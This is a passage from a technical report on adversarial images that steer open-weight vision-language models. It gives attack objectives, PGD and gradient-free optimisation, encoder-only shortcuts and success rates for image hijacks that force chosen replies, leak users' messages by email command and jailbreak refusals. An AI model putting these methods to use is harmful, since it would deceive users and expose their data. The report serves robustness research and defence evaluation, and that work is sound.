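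Putting image and text in the same sequence may still make steering easier, and it leaves a developer with no obvious place to enforce a boundary between them. But LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and OpenFlamingo share the more basic property that every step from pixels to word probabilities is a smooth calculation, so an attacker can compute a gradient through the whole chain.

### Refusals learned from text

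Researchers can use ordinary pictures to study whether refusals learned from text still work when images are added. This question is separate from whether an attacker can optimise a picture to steer the output.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used 1,110 malicious questions, each paired with a harmless image that wasn't needed to answer it. They changed or removed the image and had another language model judge whether each reply was safe.

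| Input with the harmful question | Unsafe replies, LLaVA-1.5-7B | Unsafe replies, LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 61.5% | 31.8% |
| Blank image | 56.9% | 38.5% |
| Image with random noise | 57.2% | 32.9% |
| Caption in place of the image | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| No image or caption | 1.9% | 0.7% |

A blank image increased unsafe replies about as much as a real one, so the content of the picture can't explain the effect. The size of the effect depends on the questions, however. On a second set, jailbreak prompts collected from the internet, the 7B model gave unsafe replies to 21.5% with an image and 12.7% without.

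Liu, Shang and colleagues think that an image moves the language model's internal vectors away from the region where it learned to refuse. They compared the vector at the last input position with and without an image, and the two groups separated clearly. They then tried to undo the shift. With h for the vector when the model sees the real image, h_blank for a meaningless image and h_text for no image, the corrected vector is

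h* = h + α(h_text − h_blank),

where α sets the strength of the correction. One version of this correction cut the 7B model's unsafe replies from 61.5% to 3.2%, without any retraining. Its accuracy on ScienceQA fell by about two points.

In *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024) suggest that training on images made vision-language models forget how to handle harmful prompts, though they did not test this explanation directly. They compared three vision-language models with the language models they were built from. They asked 40 harmful questions, first plainly and then with each of four jailbreak texts in front, and labelled all 1,800 replies by hand. All three vision-language models gave more harmful replies than their text-only counterparts. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of harmful replies was 6 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on the plain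 questions and 27.5 points higher with the jailbreak texts.

Pantazopoulos and colleagues used a white image to stand for text-only input, but the results of Liu, Shang and colleagues in the table above show that models respond very differently to a blank image than to no image. The white-image comparison therefore can't separate forgetting from the immediate effect of an image.

*Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) also attributes the loss of safety to forgetting, and argues that harmful examples in the training data contribute significantly. It reports that an automatic filter flagged 247 such examples in LLaVA-1.5's data, about one in 2,700. But it also found that the fine-tuned models accepted more harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to "shoot a photo". This looks more like a general drop in refusals than an effect of a few harmful examples.

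LLaVA-1.5 still refused nearly all the harmful questions that came without a picture, so its language model can't have completely lost the ability to refuse. But LLaVA's image examples nearly always show an assistant answering the question, so the model may have learned to comply only when a question comes with a picture. The correction to the internal vectors would probably work in that case too.

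None of these experiments used an optimised image. Weak refusals help a user who wants a jailbreak, but they make little difference to attacks that use a planted image. The effect also varies between models. LLaVA-LLaMA-2 complied with very few of the harmful requests that Bailey and colleagues paired with an ordinary photograph, though their set of requests was different.

### A frozen encoder that many models share

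LLaVA uses a frozen copy of CLIP, so it inherited whatever sensitivity CLIP already had to small changes in an image. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (2026) notes that many training pipelines also freeze the encoder and update only the connector and the language model, and that this may leave the encoder without defences.

Unfreezing the encoder might not help, because training on ordinary pictures does little to make a network ignore tiny changes that never occur in them. Meta updated the encoder of Llama 3.2 Vision while training the model on billions of images, and attacks still lowered its accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has a different encoder from LLaVA's, but without a defence, its accuracy under attack fell to 28.7% on image captions and 37.9% on questions about images, according to *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026). Training the encoder on adversarial images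 does change its behaviour, but it has drawbacks.

Other design choices have made less difference than one might hope. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared four encoders, each paired with the same 7-billion-parameter version of Vicuna. CLIP and SigLIP, a similar encoder from Google, were trained on varied web images, and the other two on a narrower range. The paper proposes that the variety of training images affects robustness. Fox and colleagues, summarizing the same group's work, report that neither a higher image resolution nor a larger language model made the models more robust.

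Sharing an encoder has a different consequence from freezing it. *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes CLIP and similar networks as standard visual backbones for vision-language models, so an attacker who studies one encoder learns something about many products. The attacker can also leave out the language model altogether. In an encoder-only attack, with f for the encoder and D for some measure of distance, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes

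D(f(x + δ), f(x))

as large as possible within the budget. This is much cheaper than running gradients through 13 billion parameters.

Attacking only the image encoder limits what the attacker can achieve. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that most encoder-only attacks assume that the target uses the same encoder or a very similar one. They compared the fifth of image patches that mattered most to CLIP ViT-L/14 with the fifth that mattered most to LLaVA-1.5. The overlap, measured as shared patches divided by all patches in either group, was 0.112, about the same as the 0.111 expected from two random selections of that size. The comparison relied on attention maps, which are a rough guide to what a network uses, but it suggests that even an attacker with LLaVA's own type of encoder can waste much of the allowed change to the image on parts that hardly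 affect the answer.

### Does the connector matter?

A connector passes changes in the image on to the language model, so its design might make those changes larger or smaller. With LLaVA's single matrix, the effect is exact. If an attack changes CLIP's output by ΔZ, the visual tokens change by

ΔH = W · ΔZ.

The two-layer connector in LLaVA-1.5 responds to small changes in much the same way. The curved function between its two matrices multiplies the change in each number by the curve's slope at that point, which usually weakens some changes without blocking them.

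*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) describes a Q-Former as a set of trained query vectors that use attention to collect information from the image. The number of queries is fixed, so the output length doesn't depend on the number of image patches. Developers first train the Q-Former on tasks such as matching images to text, then connect it to the language model. The Q-Former's outputs go into the same sequence as the words.

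Llama 3.2 Vision uses cross-attention and puts no visual tokens in the text sequence. Meta added a new layer after every fourth layer of the language model, and in these layers the text positions attend directly to the image encoder's vectors. Meta kept the language model's weights fixed while training the new layers so that the model would behave as before on plain text.

| Connector | Example | How the image reaches the language model | Published attack result |
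|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix | Original LLaVA | One visual token per patch | 100% success, distortion 0.86 |
| Two matrices | LLaVA-1.5 | One visual token per patch | Accuracy 87.4% → 79.0% at 8/255 |
| Q-Former | MiniGPT-4 | 32 visual tokens per image | 100% success, distortion 2.5–2.7 |
| Trained vectors inside the model | LLaMA-Adapter | Added at internal layers | 100% success, distortion 3.9 |
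| Cross-attention | Llama 3.2 Vision | Read through added layers | Accuracy 42.8% → 33.0% at 8/255 |

The distortion figures come from Carlini and colleagues and the accuracy figures from Fox and colleagues. The two groups measured different things, so the figures aren't comparable.

Each connector in the table came with its own encoder and training, so the distortions don't establish that simple connectors do worst. A Q-Former may lose some of the attacker's changes because it compresses the image into fewer vectors. But the attack succeeded against every connector, and all of them allow an attacker to compute a gradient.

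Connectors are also hard to compare on their own. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025) argues that, in LLaVA-style models, the connector and the early layers of the language model together do the job that a Q-Former does elsewhere. If so, those early layers are functionally part of LLaVA's connector, and replacing the matrix with a Q-Former would change only part of it.

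### LLaVA-1.5 against Llama 3.2 Vision

The most direct comparison of two such designs is the December 2025 study by Fox and colleagues at Edinburgh Napier University. They attacked LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision on 500 questions about photographs, drawn at random from the standard VQA v2 test. The white-box attack was untargeted, meaning it was designed to make the model's answers worse without steering them toward a particular wrong answer. It used PGD, with 5 steps at the smallest budget and 30 at the largest.

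| Budget (ε) | LLaVA-1.5-13B accuracy | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

Llama's run at the largest budget used a fresh sample of questions, on which it scored 41.6% without an attack.

Fox and colleagues conclude that Llama 3.2 Vision was more robust than LLaVA, because it lost at most 10.4 percentage points while LLaVA lost up to 36. They tentatively attribute the difference to Llama's cross-attention design and much larger training set.

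That conclusion depends on how one measures the loss, because Llama started with far lower accuracy. At 8/255, LLaVA lost about a tenth of its correct answers and Llama lost nearly a quarter. Llama lost a smaller share only at 128/255 and above, where the attacker may change the picture so much that anyone would notice.

Llama's starting score is also suspiciously low. Meta reports 75.2% on the full test, but Fox and colleagues got 42.8%. They suspect a problem in their own set-up, such as the prompt format or the image processing. If Llama was already failing for an unrelated reason, its results are weak evidence of how it would fail under attack.

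The attack seems to have been weak. A larger perturbation limit allows every image that a smaller one does, so a thorough search should never do worse with it. Yet Llama's accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. Sampling error of 3 to 4 points may explain part of this rise. LLaVA also still answered half the questions correctly at 255/255, when the attack could replace the entire photograph. Some questions have an obvious answer without the picture, and the scoring accepted partial matches, but 30 steps may also have been too few.

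Even a flawless version of this experiment couldn't isolate the effect of the connector, because the two models differ in at least four other ways. LLaVA-1.5 has a smaller encoder and a larger language model than Llama. It was trained on about a million examples, compared with about 6 billion image-text pairs for Llama, and its language model was retrained while Llama's stayed fixed. A proper test would train several connectors with the same encoder, language model and data, then attack each resulting model equally hard. It should also measure whether targeted attacks succeed, since a drop in accuracy shows only that an image can confuse a model, not that it can dictate the text.

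### What open models use in 2026

Most vision-language models still have the same three parts as LLaVA, but developers now differ in whether they train the encoder. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) reports that Google kept Gemma 3's encoder frozen, while the developers of InternVL3 continued training theirs together with the rest of the model. Chen and colleagues describe this joint training as common practice.

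Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 401 million of them in the vision encoder, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. The encoder still cuts images into patches 14 pixels wide, as CLIP does. The configuration in SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists the connector as a "patch merger", which presumably combines neighbouring patches before passing them on. The preceding model, Kimi K2.5, used a small network much like LLaVA-1.5's as its connector, according to Lockwood's *kimi k2.5*.

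The main change is that Moonshot trained Kimi K3's encoder from scratch together with the language model, so it isn't a public component that other developers had already adopted. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) compared models of up to 6.4 billion parameters that differed only in how they handled images, using the same data and total computation. An encoder trained from scratch did as well as one that had been trained separately beforehand. A developer with enough computing power can therefore avoid a shared encoder without losing performance, though smaller teams will probably keep using the free ones.

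Most models in Google's Gemma 4 family have a separate image encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, which Google kept frozen during the main training, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoder and feeds image patches almost directly into the language model. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) found that its early and middle layers process the image as a separate encoder would. Damaging the vectors at the image positions strongly affected the output when done at layers up to 22, near the middle of the network.

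It is unclear whether other developers will follow. Chen and colleagues predict that encoder-free models will match models with encoders once training reaches around 10²² arithmetic operations, about a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. Brown and colleagues trained slightly past that point and found that encoder-free models still lagged on questions about images. The two teams used different kinds of language model and different measures of success, which may explain the disagreement. Both teams measured performance and training compute but did not attack their models with adversarial images.

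All these designs still accept near-continuous pixels and let them influence the generated text, so the strongest of the four explanations applies to Kimi K3 and Gemma 4 as much as to LLaVA. Encoder-free models do remove one shortcut, because they have no small separate network that an attacker could study alone. The attacker has to compute the gradient through the language model's own layers, which requires the model's weights.

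## Why do open weights make it practical to optimise an image?

A person with LLaVA-LLaMA-2's weights can compute how a small change to each of an image's 150,528 colour values would affect the probability that the model produces any given text. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to compute all these effects. A person who can only send images and read replies has to estimate them by trial and error, which takes far more runs of the model. For many attacks, the public weights of the image encoder alone are enough.

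### From the output back to the pixels

The calculation uses the chain rule. Suppose a small increase in one pixel's red value raises a number in a CLIP patch vector by 0.2 times as much. The connector turns each unit of change in that number into 0.5 units in a visual token, and the language model turns each unit there into 3 units of log-probability for some word. Along this route, the word's log-probability rises by 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3 times the increase in the red value. The red value's full effect is the sum of its effects along every route through the network. Software for training neural networks computes this sum by backpropagation, which starts at the output and works back one layer at a time.

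In LLaVA-LLaMA-2, the calculation runs back through the language model, the connector and then CLIP. With Z for CLIP's patch vectors, H for the visual tokens and W for the connector's matrix, as before, the last two steps are

∂Loss/∂Z = Wᵀ · ∂Loss/∂H and ∂Loss/∂x = Jᵀ · ∂Loss/∂Z,

where J holds the slope of each of CLIP's outputs with respect to each colour value. Every step depends on the weights of the layer it passes through, so the attacker needs all of them.

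LLaVA's developers already did most of the calculation needed to optimise an image in their first training stage. To adjust the projection matrix W, they carried the gradient back through the language model, which was frozen but still let gradients pass through. An attacker carries the gradient further back, through CLIP, and changes the image instead of W.

### The attacker's objective

The attacker chooses a target text and a set of prompts that users might send. With t₁ to t_L for the tokens of the target and Q for the set of prompts, the usual loss is

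Loss(x) = − Σ (over q in Q) Σ (over l) log p(t_l | x, q, t₁, …, t_{l−1}).

This is cross-entropy, the same loss used to train LLaVA to give good answers. Summing it over many prompts favours an image that works whatever the user asks. Bailey and colleagues drew on the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a public dataset, and tested their images on instructions they had held back. The target output can also depend on the prompt, as when the attacker wants the model to copy the user's message into an email command.

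The attacker computes each term in the loss as if the model had already written the earlier target tokens correctly. This technique, called teacher forcing, lets the attacker score the whole target in one run. Carlini and colleagues point out that the alternative is to generate the reply one token at a time and carry the gradient back through every run.

A low loss under teacher forcing doesn't guarantee that the model will write the target, because in use the model continues from its own output. If every target token is the most probable one at its position, software that always picks the most probable token will reproduce the target exactly. If each token in a 20-token target has a probability of 0.95, software that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities will write the whole target only 36% of the time.

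Some goals are hard to express as a target text. Bailey and colleagues wanted an image that would make the model behave as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Most prompts, such as a question about the capital of the United States, have the same answer wherever the tower is, so example answers would provide little information for optimising the image. They instead gave the model the false statement as text, recorded the probabilities it assigned to every token in the vocabulary, and optimised an image to reproduce those probabilities without the statement. The statement shifts the probabilities slightly even when the answer stays the same, and the optimisation can use those shifts.

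### Projected gradient descent

A common form of the PGD update is

x_{k+1} = clip(x_k − α · sign(∇Loss(x_k))),

where α is the step size and ∇Loss is the gradient with respect to the colour values. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value moves by the same amount. The clip function is the projection. It returns any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the budget, and keeps all values within the range that an image allows.

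With a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2, a red value that starts at 120 reaches 128 after four steps if the gradient keeps indicating a higher value. A fifth step would bring it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later changes direction, the value moves back down.

The optimisation treats colour values as continuous, so Bailey and colleagues rounded their images to whole numbers afterwards. Rounding moves a value by at most half a level. This matters little when each value may change by up to 8 levels, but when the limit is 1 level, rounding can undo half of the allowed change.

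### A linear example

Example numbers show how large the combined effect of many tiny changes can be. Suppose that a token's score, the logarithm of its odds, depends on the colour values in a straight line. Assume also that the slopes have an average size of 0.001, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker with a budget of 8/255 moves every value in the helpful direction, the score rises by

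150,528 × (8/255) × 0.001 ≈ 4.7.

This multiplies the token's odds by e^4.7, or about 110, so it raises a probability of one in a thousand to about one in ten.

Now suppose that each value moves just as far but in a random direction. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score depends on the square root of the number of values:

√150,528 × (8/255) × 0.001 ≈ 0.012.

The odds change by about 1%. The two altered images differ from the original by equal amounts at every pixel, but the coordinated change has nearly 400 times the effect. A model can therefore handle ordinary noise well and still be easy to attack. With the weights, an attacker can work out whether to raise or lower each value.

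In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues compare this effect to "accidental steganography", in which a model responds to a faint pattern that matches its weights rather than to much stronger signals in the same picture.

### Where real networks differ

The slope of 0.001 is an assumption for the example, and real slopes depend on the size of the image. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, in many standard networks before training, the sum of the slopes' absolute values grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. LLaVA-1.5's images have 2.25 times as many colour values as LLaVA-LLaMA-2's, so the attacker's effect would be 1.5 times as large under the square-root rule, compared with 2.25 times under the straight-line argument with fixed slopes.

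The slopes also change as the image changes. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) describes an early hypothesis that networks are approximately linear over large regions of their input. If a vision-language model were exactly linear within the budget, the slopes would stay the same, and the attacker would need only one gradient to move every value to the edge of the budget.

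Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, measured the effect of a single optimisation step. They attacked OpenFlamingo, which uses the same type of CLIP encoder as LLaVA, on 100 photographs with a perturbation budget of 1/255. Their first step was as large as the whole budget. In the untargeted attack, they tried to make captions worse, as measured by overlap with human captions, and in the targeted attack, they tried to make the model write a caption they had chosen.

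| Steps | Caption score after untargeted attack | Success of targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.9 | 0% |
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 11.3 | 69% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

For comparison, unaltered photographs scored about 84 in the larger test, and human captions shuffled between photographs scored about 3. Ten steps spoiled many captions but never produced the chosen one. The straight-line argument therefore explains fairly well why small changes matter, but it is a poor guide to how much work a precise attack takes.

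The length of the target also matters. Images optimised for 500 steps with a budget of 1/255 made OpenFlamingo produce a four-word request to reset a password in 52% of cases, but an eight-word false claim about vaccination in only 4%. A larger budget of 4/255 raised these figures to 100% and 84%. An image that has to work with many prompts is even harder to make, because the prompts' gradients differ and partly cancel.

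### What the computation costs

The early studies used quite different amounts of computation. Schlarmann and Hein stopped at 500 steps in their main tests only because they lacked the computing power for more, and they expected longer runs to work better. Qi and colleagues ran 5,000 steps to make the model more likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences, using eight at a time.

| Study | Model | What the image had to do | Length of optimisation |
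|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Original LLaVA and others | Make a reply begin with a chosen phrase | Up to 500 steps |
| Schlarmann and Hein | OpenFlamingo | Produce one exact caption | 500 steps in the main tests |
| Qi and colleagues | MiniGPT-4 and others | Make 66 sentences more likely | 5,000 steps |
| Bailey and colleagues | LLaVA-LLaMA-2 | Produce one exact reply to any prompt | Up to 12 hours on one A100 |
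| Bailey and colleagues | LLaVA-LLaMA-2 | Make the model treat a false statement as true | Up to 30,000 steps |

Processor time is easier to interpret than the number of steps, since one step may cover a single prompt or a whole batch. In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) report that the method of Qi and colleagues took 6 hours and 62 gigabytes of memory on LLaVA-LLaMA-2. The weights fill 26 gigabytes of this, and backpropagation also has to store intermediate results from every layer.

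Even the 12-hour runs use little computing time compared with the 208 processor-hours it took to train LLaVA-1.5, let alone the time it took to train CLIP and LLaMA-2. The attacker doesn't have to repeat any of that training, because the trained weights can be downloaded. They also need to optimise the image only once, since a finished image hijack works on many prompts and anyone can copy it.

### Attacks that need only CLIP

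An encoder-only attack avoids most of this computation, because CLIP has about 2% of the parameters in LLaVA-LLaMA-2. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) found that the encoder made up between 1.6% and 18% of four newer open models. On one of them, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, their encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds on an Nvidia H100 processor, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success. The full attack's failure may be due as much to its settings as to its difficulty.

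*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses only CLIP's weights and the image. The attacker doesn't need to know the question, the correct answer or which language model will receive CLIP's output. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the patch vectors of the original image and those of the altered one, so that CLIP's output no longer represents what the image shows.

They give a mathematical reason to expect this to reach the language model. If the connector is a single matrix W, then

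‖ΔH‖ ≥ σ_min(W) · ‖ΔZ‖,

where the bars measure the overall size of a change and σ_min(W), the smallest singular value of W, is the least amount by which W can stretch a vector. As long as σ_min(W) is above zero, the connector can't cancel a change in CLIP's output. The bound fits the single matrix in LLaVA-LLaMA-2. It doesn't cover the two-layer connector of LLaVA-1.5, which is the version they tested, and it doesn't show that the text will change. The evidence for that comes from their experiments.

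Mei and colleagues attacked two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, using 100 steps and a perturbation limit of 4/255. They scored captions by their overlap with human captions, and the other two tests by accuracy.

| Test | LLaVA-1.5-13B before | LLaVA-1.5-13B after | Average fall over three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 119.2 | 6.5 | 94.5% |
| Questions about text in images (TextVQA) | 39.0 | 8.6 | 75.7% |
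| General questions about images (VQAv2) | 75.6 | 37.6 | 45.2% |

The 75.7% fall given for visual question answering in the paper's summary is for TextVQA alone. Mei and colleagues suggest that captions suffer most because the model relies more on the image when it writes them, and more on the user's words when it answers a question. They found some support for this in the model's attention. Answers to general questions also hold up better because the model can guess many of them, which it can hardly do with the words on a sign.

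Details of the loss made a large difference. Attacking only CLIP's class token, which LLaVA discards, left the smaller LLaVA-1.5 with a caption score of 25.5, while attacking the patch vectors left it with 7.1. When the researchers measured the change by ordinary distance instead of cosine similarity, the score stayed at 39.6. They think ordinary distance lets the attack succeed by changing mainly a few numbers that the connector largely ignores.

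On the full set of COCO captions, a faster version of the encoder-only attack, which leaves out the language model, took 5.3 hours with 50 steps and a budget of 8/255, compared with an estimated 41.9 hours for a strong attack through the whole model. The full attack lowered the caption score to 3.1, compared with 5.5 for the faster attack, and reduced TextVQA accuracy to zero, compared with 9.4%.

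*PA-Attack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method from the same group. It pushes the patch vectors towards the average features of a set of very different pictures, and concentrates on the patches that CLIP attends to most. The paper reports that scores fell by an average of 75.1% across several tasks and models.

### Choosing the output with CLIP alone

VEAttack only makes answers worse. An attacker who wants a particular result needs a target for CLIP's output, and the natural choice is another picture. The loss is then the distance between CLIP's outputs for the altered picture and the target picture.

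Zini and colleagues tried this with 1,000 random pairs of photographs. With a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, the altered image made the model describe the target picture in 2% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. When any wrong description counted as a success, the rate was at least 93% on all four models. Random pairs make a hard test because the attack might have to make a model describe a photograph of a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp.

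In *Jailbreak in Pieces*, Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023) got past refusals by optimising a harmless-looking image until CLIP produced nearly the same output for it as for a picture of a forbidden subject. They then paired the image with a vague, innocently worded question, so the language model took the subject from the image. The optimisation needed only CLIP and took 10 to 15 minutes on a T4, a modest processor available through Google Colab.

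Shayegani and colleagues compared four kinds of target for the optimised image on the original LLaVA. Pictures of the subject and pictures of written words each succeeded in 84.9% of attempts, and pictures that combined the two succeeded in 87.0%. A target made by CLIP's text network succeeded in only 0.7%. Although CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, their embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space. The researchers think that an image optimised to match a sentence ends up far from the region of real pictures, where the language model can't interpret it.

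An attack that uses only the image encoder can make LLaVA respond as though it had seen a different picture, which is sometimes enough for a jailbreak. Shayegani and colleagues also used pictures of written instructions as targets. The model sometimes followed the hidden instruction, but rarely when told to reveal its own prompt. In informal tests, Bailey and colleagues failed to bring an image's embedding close enough to that of a written instruction to affect the model. An attacker who wants to dictate an exact reply to any question has good reason to use the gradient through the language model as well.

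### Estimating the gradient without the weights

An attacker without the weights can still measure slopes by changing the image and observing how the output changes. Measuring a single gradient by changing one colour value at a time would take more than 150,000 runs. Guan and colleagues instead changed all the values at once in a random direction. This method, called simultaneous perturbation, is a form of zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives.

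With Δ for a list of random numbers, one for each colour value, and h for a very small step, the estimated slope for value i is

ĝ_i = [Loss(x + hΔ) − Loss(x − hΔ)] / (2hΔ_i).

The part in square brackets is the same for every value of i. Two runs of the model therefore give the attacker one number, from which they learn only whether the random direction as a whole raises or lowers the loss. The attacker steps in the better of the two directions and draws new random numbers. Most of each step is wasted, just as most of the random change in the linear example cancelled out.

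Guan and colleagues compared their method with the gradient attack of Qi and colleagues on LLaVA-LLaMA-2, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, another open vision-language model. Their own method used 50,000 iterations, and the gradient attack used 5,000. By their formula, each iteration takes two runs, though they also give 50,000 as the total number of runs.

| Model | Time and memory with gradients | Time and memory without gradients |
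|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-LLaMA-2 | 6 hours, 62 GB | 48 hours, 30 GB |
| InstructBLIP | 3 hours, 38 GB | 22 hours, 29 GB |
| MiniGPT-4 | 9 hours, 32 GB | 55 hours, 16 GB |

The paper's text gives 5 hours for optimising an image against MiniGPT-4 without gradients, but its table gives 55, which is more consistent with the times for the other two models. The gradient-free method uses less memory because it doesn't store intermediate results for backpropagation, so it could also appeal to someone who has the weights but only a processor with little memory.

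The search itself may not have worked well. In the linear example, a random direction gives between a few hundredths and a few tenths of a percent of the gain from the gradient, so ten times as many iterations should fall far short of making up the difference. Guan and colleagues report that the loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily. On LLaVA-LLaMA-2, the share of toxic replies in one test rose to about 61% and was almost the same at every perturbation budget. They compared their images with clean ones but not with random noise of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the optimisation.

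The "black-box" setting also gives an attacker more information than a chat window does. The loss uses the probability that the model gives to a chosen harmful text, which a service that returns only its own replies doesn't reveal. An attacker would need a service that scores text supplied by the user, or would have to work from the replies alone. They would also have to send tens of thousands of similar images to a company that can charge for them, limit them or notice the pattern. With downloaded weights, the attacker works in private and can repeat a failed attempt as often as they like.

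### Released weights can't be recalled

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for every user at once. The developers of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version and take down the old files, but they can't change the copies people already have. Anyone who kept the 26.1 gigabytes of LLaVA-LLaMA-2 can go on optimising images against it indefinitely. An image that works on one copy will keep working for as long as someone runs that copy with the same settings.

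A corrected model can still protect the people who install it. If a developer replaces the model in an application, the attacker's old gradients no longer describe that application exactly, so an image optimised on the old model may not work. But no one has a list of all the applications that use LLaVA or CLIP, and nothing forces their owners to update. A developer who replaces CLIP also has to retrain the connector, unless the new encoder produces very similar output for ordinary pictures.

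### The same access helps defenders

Defenders need gradients for much the same reason as attackers. To test whether a model resists the worst image within a budget, they have to search for that image, and a weak search can make a fragile model look safe, as Carlini and colleagues found with text attacks. They write that the ultimate purpose of such work is to improve how defences are evaluated, not to produce better attacks.

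Access to the weights also helps expose defences that only appear to work. Bailey and colleagues warn about obfuscated gradients, which occur when a defence makes the gradient useless but adversarial images still exist. A standard attack then fails, and the developer believes the model is secure until someone designs an attack that gets around the defence. A tester who can inspect the whole model is much more likely to notice this before an attacker does.

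*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) compares the captions LLaVA produces under attack when it uses different robust encoders, which are trained on adversarial images. Making such an encoder also requires gradients, because the training has to produce new adversarial images as the weights change. Attacks that need less computation make both testing and training easier. Mei and colleagues note that VEAttack is fast enough to test a model on complete datasets, whereas researchers using full-model attacks have often had to use a small sample.

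## What did attacks on the CLIP and LLaMA-2 version achieve?

In a study first posted in 2023, Bailey and colleagues used white-box attacks to closely control what LLaVA-LLaMA-2 wrote. They changed each colour value in an image by at most 8/255, and could make the model answer almost every prompt with one chosen sentence, copy the user's message into an email command, or comply with most harmful requests. Making it answer as if a false claim were true took much larger changes. In the same year, Qi and colleagues attacked a variant of the model and made it write far more toxic text.

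### Behaviour Matching

Bailey and colleagues describe the attacker's goal as a behaviour, a rule B that gives the desired output for any prompt. With M for the model, C for a set of prompts and x̂ for the image, the attacker wants

M(x̂, c) ≈ B(c) for every prompt c in C.

Their method for finding such an image is called Behaviour Matching. The attacker lists the desired output for each prompt in a large training set, then uses PGD to find one image that makes all those outputs likely.

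The attacks on LLaVA-LLaMA-2 targeted three behaviours. The fixed-string attack was meant to make the model answer every prompt with the same sentence, which recommends a download from the attacker's website. The leak attack was meant to make it write a command that emails the user's message to the attacker, and the jailbreak to make it comply with harmful requests.

For the first two attacks, the researchers trained the images on the 52,000 Alpaca instructions. They used another 100 instructions to pick the best image from each run and 1,000 more for the final test. To count as a success, the fixed string had to match the target exactly, because a garbled web address is useless and odd text might make the user suspicious. The email command had to follow its template exactly and contain the user's whole message. Extra words in the body of the email were allowed, but a wrong command name counted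 as a failure.

Compliance with a harmful request is harder to write down as a target. The researchers used AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, each paired with an affirmative opening sentence. They trained the image to make the model produce that opening and relied on the model to continue. To pick the best image, they had GPT-3.5 judge the replies to 25 requests. For the final test, they read the replies to 100 other requests themselves and counted a reply as a success if it was a reasonable attempt to do what the user asked.

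### Results by budget

The table also includes the false-belief attack, which needed a different method, and an attack that used optimised text instead of an image.

| Limit on the image | Fixed string | Leak | Jailbreak | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| 64/255 | not run | not run | not run | 70% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 92% | 10% |
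| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 1/255 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Unaltered image | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Optimised text, no image | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | not run |

The fixed-string attack succeeded on 94% of prompts at 4/255 and on none at 2/255. Exact-match scoring probably exaggerates this drop, since an output with one wrong character counts as a complete failure. Schlarmann and Hein had made OpenFlamingo produce captions they chose at 1/255, but their images didn't have to override whatever a user might ask.

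The leak attack succeeded more often at 4/255 than at 8/255, although a thorough search should never do worse with a larger budget. The seven-point gap is too large to come from the choice of 1,000 test prompts, so the search at 8/255 must have ended at a less effective image. The rates therefore reflect what particular runs found, and a longer or luckier run might have done better.

The jailbreak became less effective when the researchers removed the limit on the image. Late in training, the images made the model write the affirmative opening and then stop without helping the user. Training had overfitted the images to the target text, which was only a proxy for compliance.

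Under the two tightest limits, the model complied with 8% and 10% of harmful requests, compared with 4% for the unaltered photograph. Chance could easily produce differences of this size with only 100 requests, although Bailey and colleagues write that the attack raised compliance under every limit they tested. Chance does not explain the 92% compliance at 8/255, since the true rate is between about 85% and 96% after allowing for sampling error.

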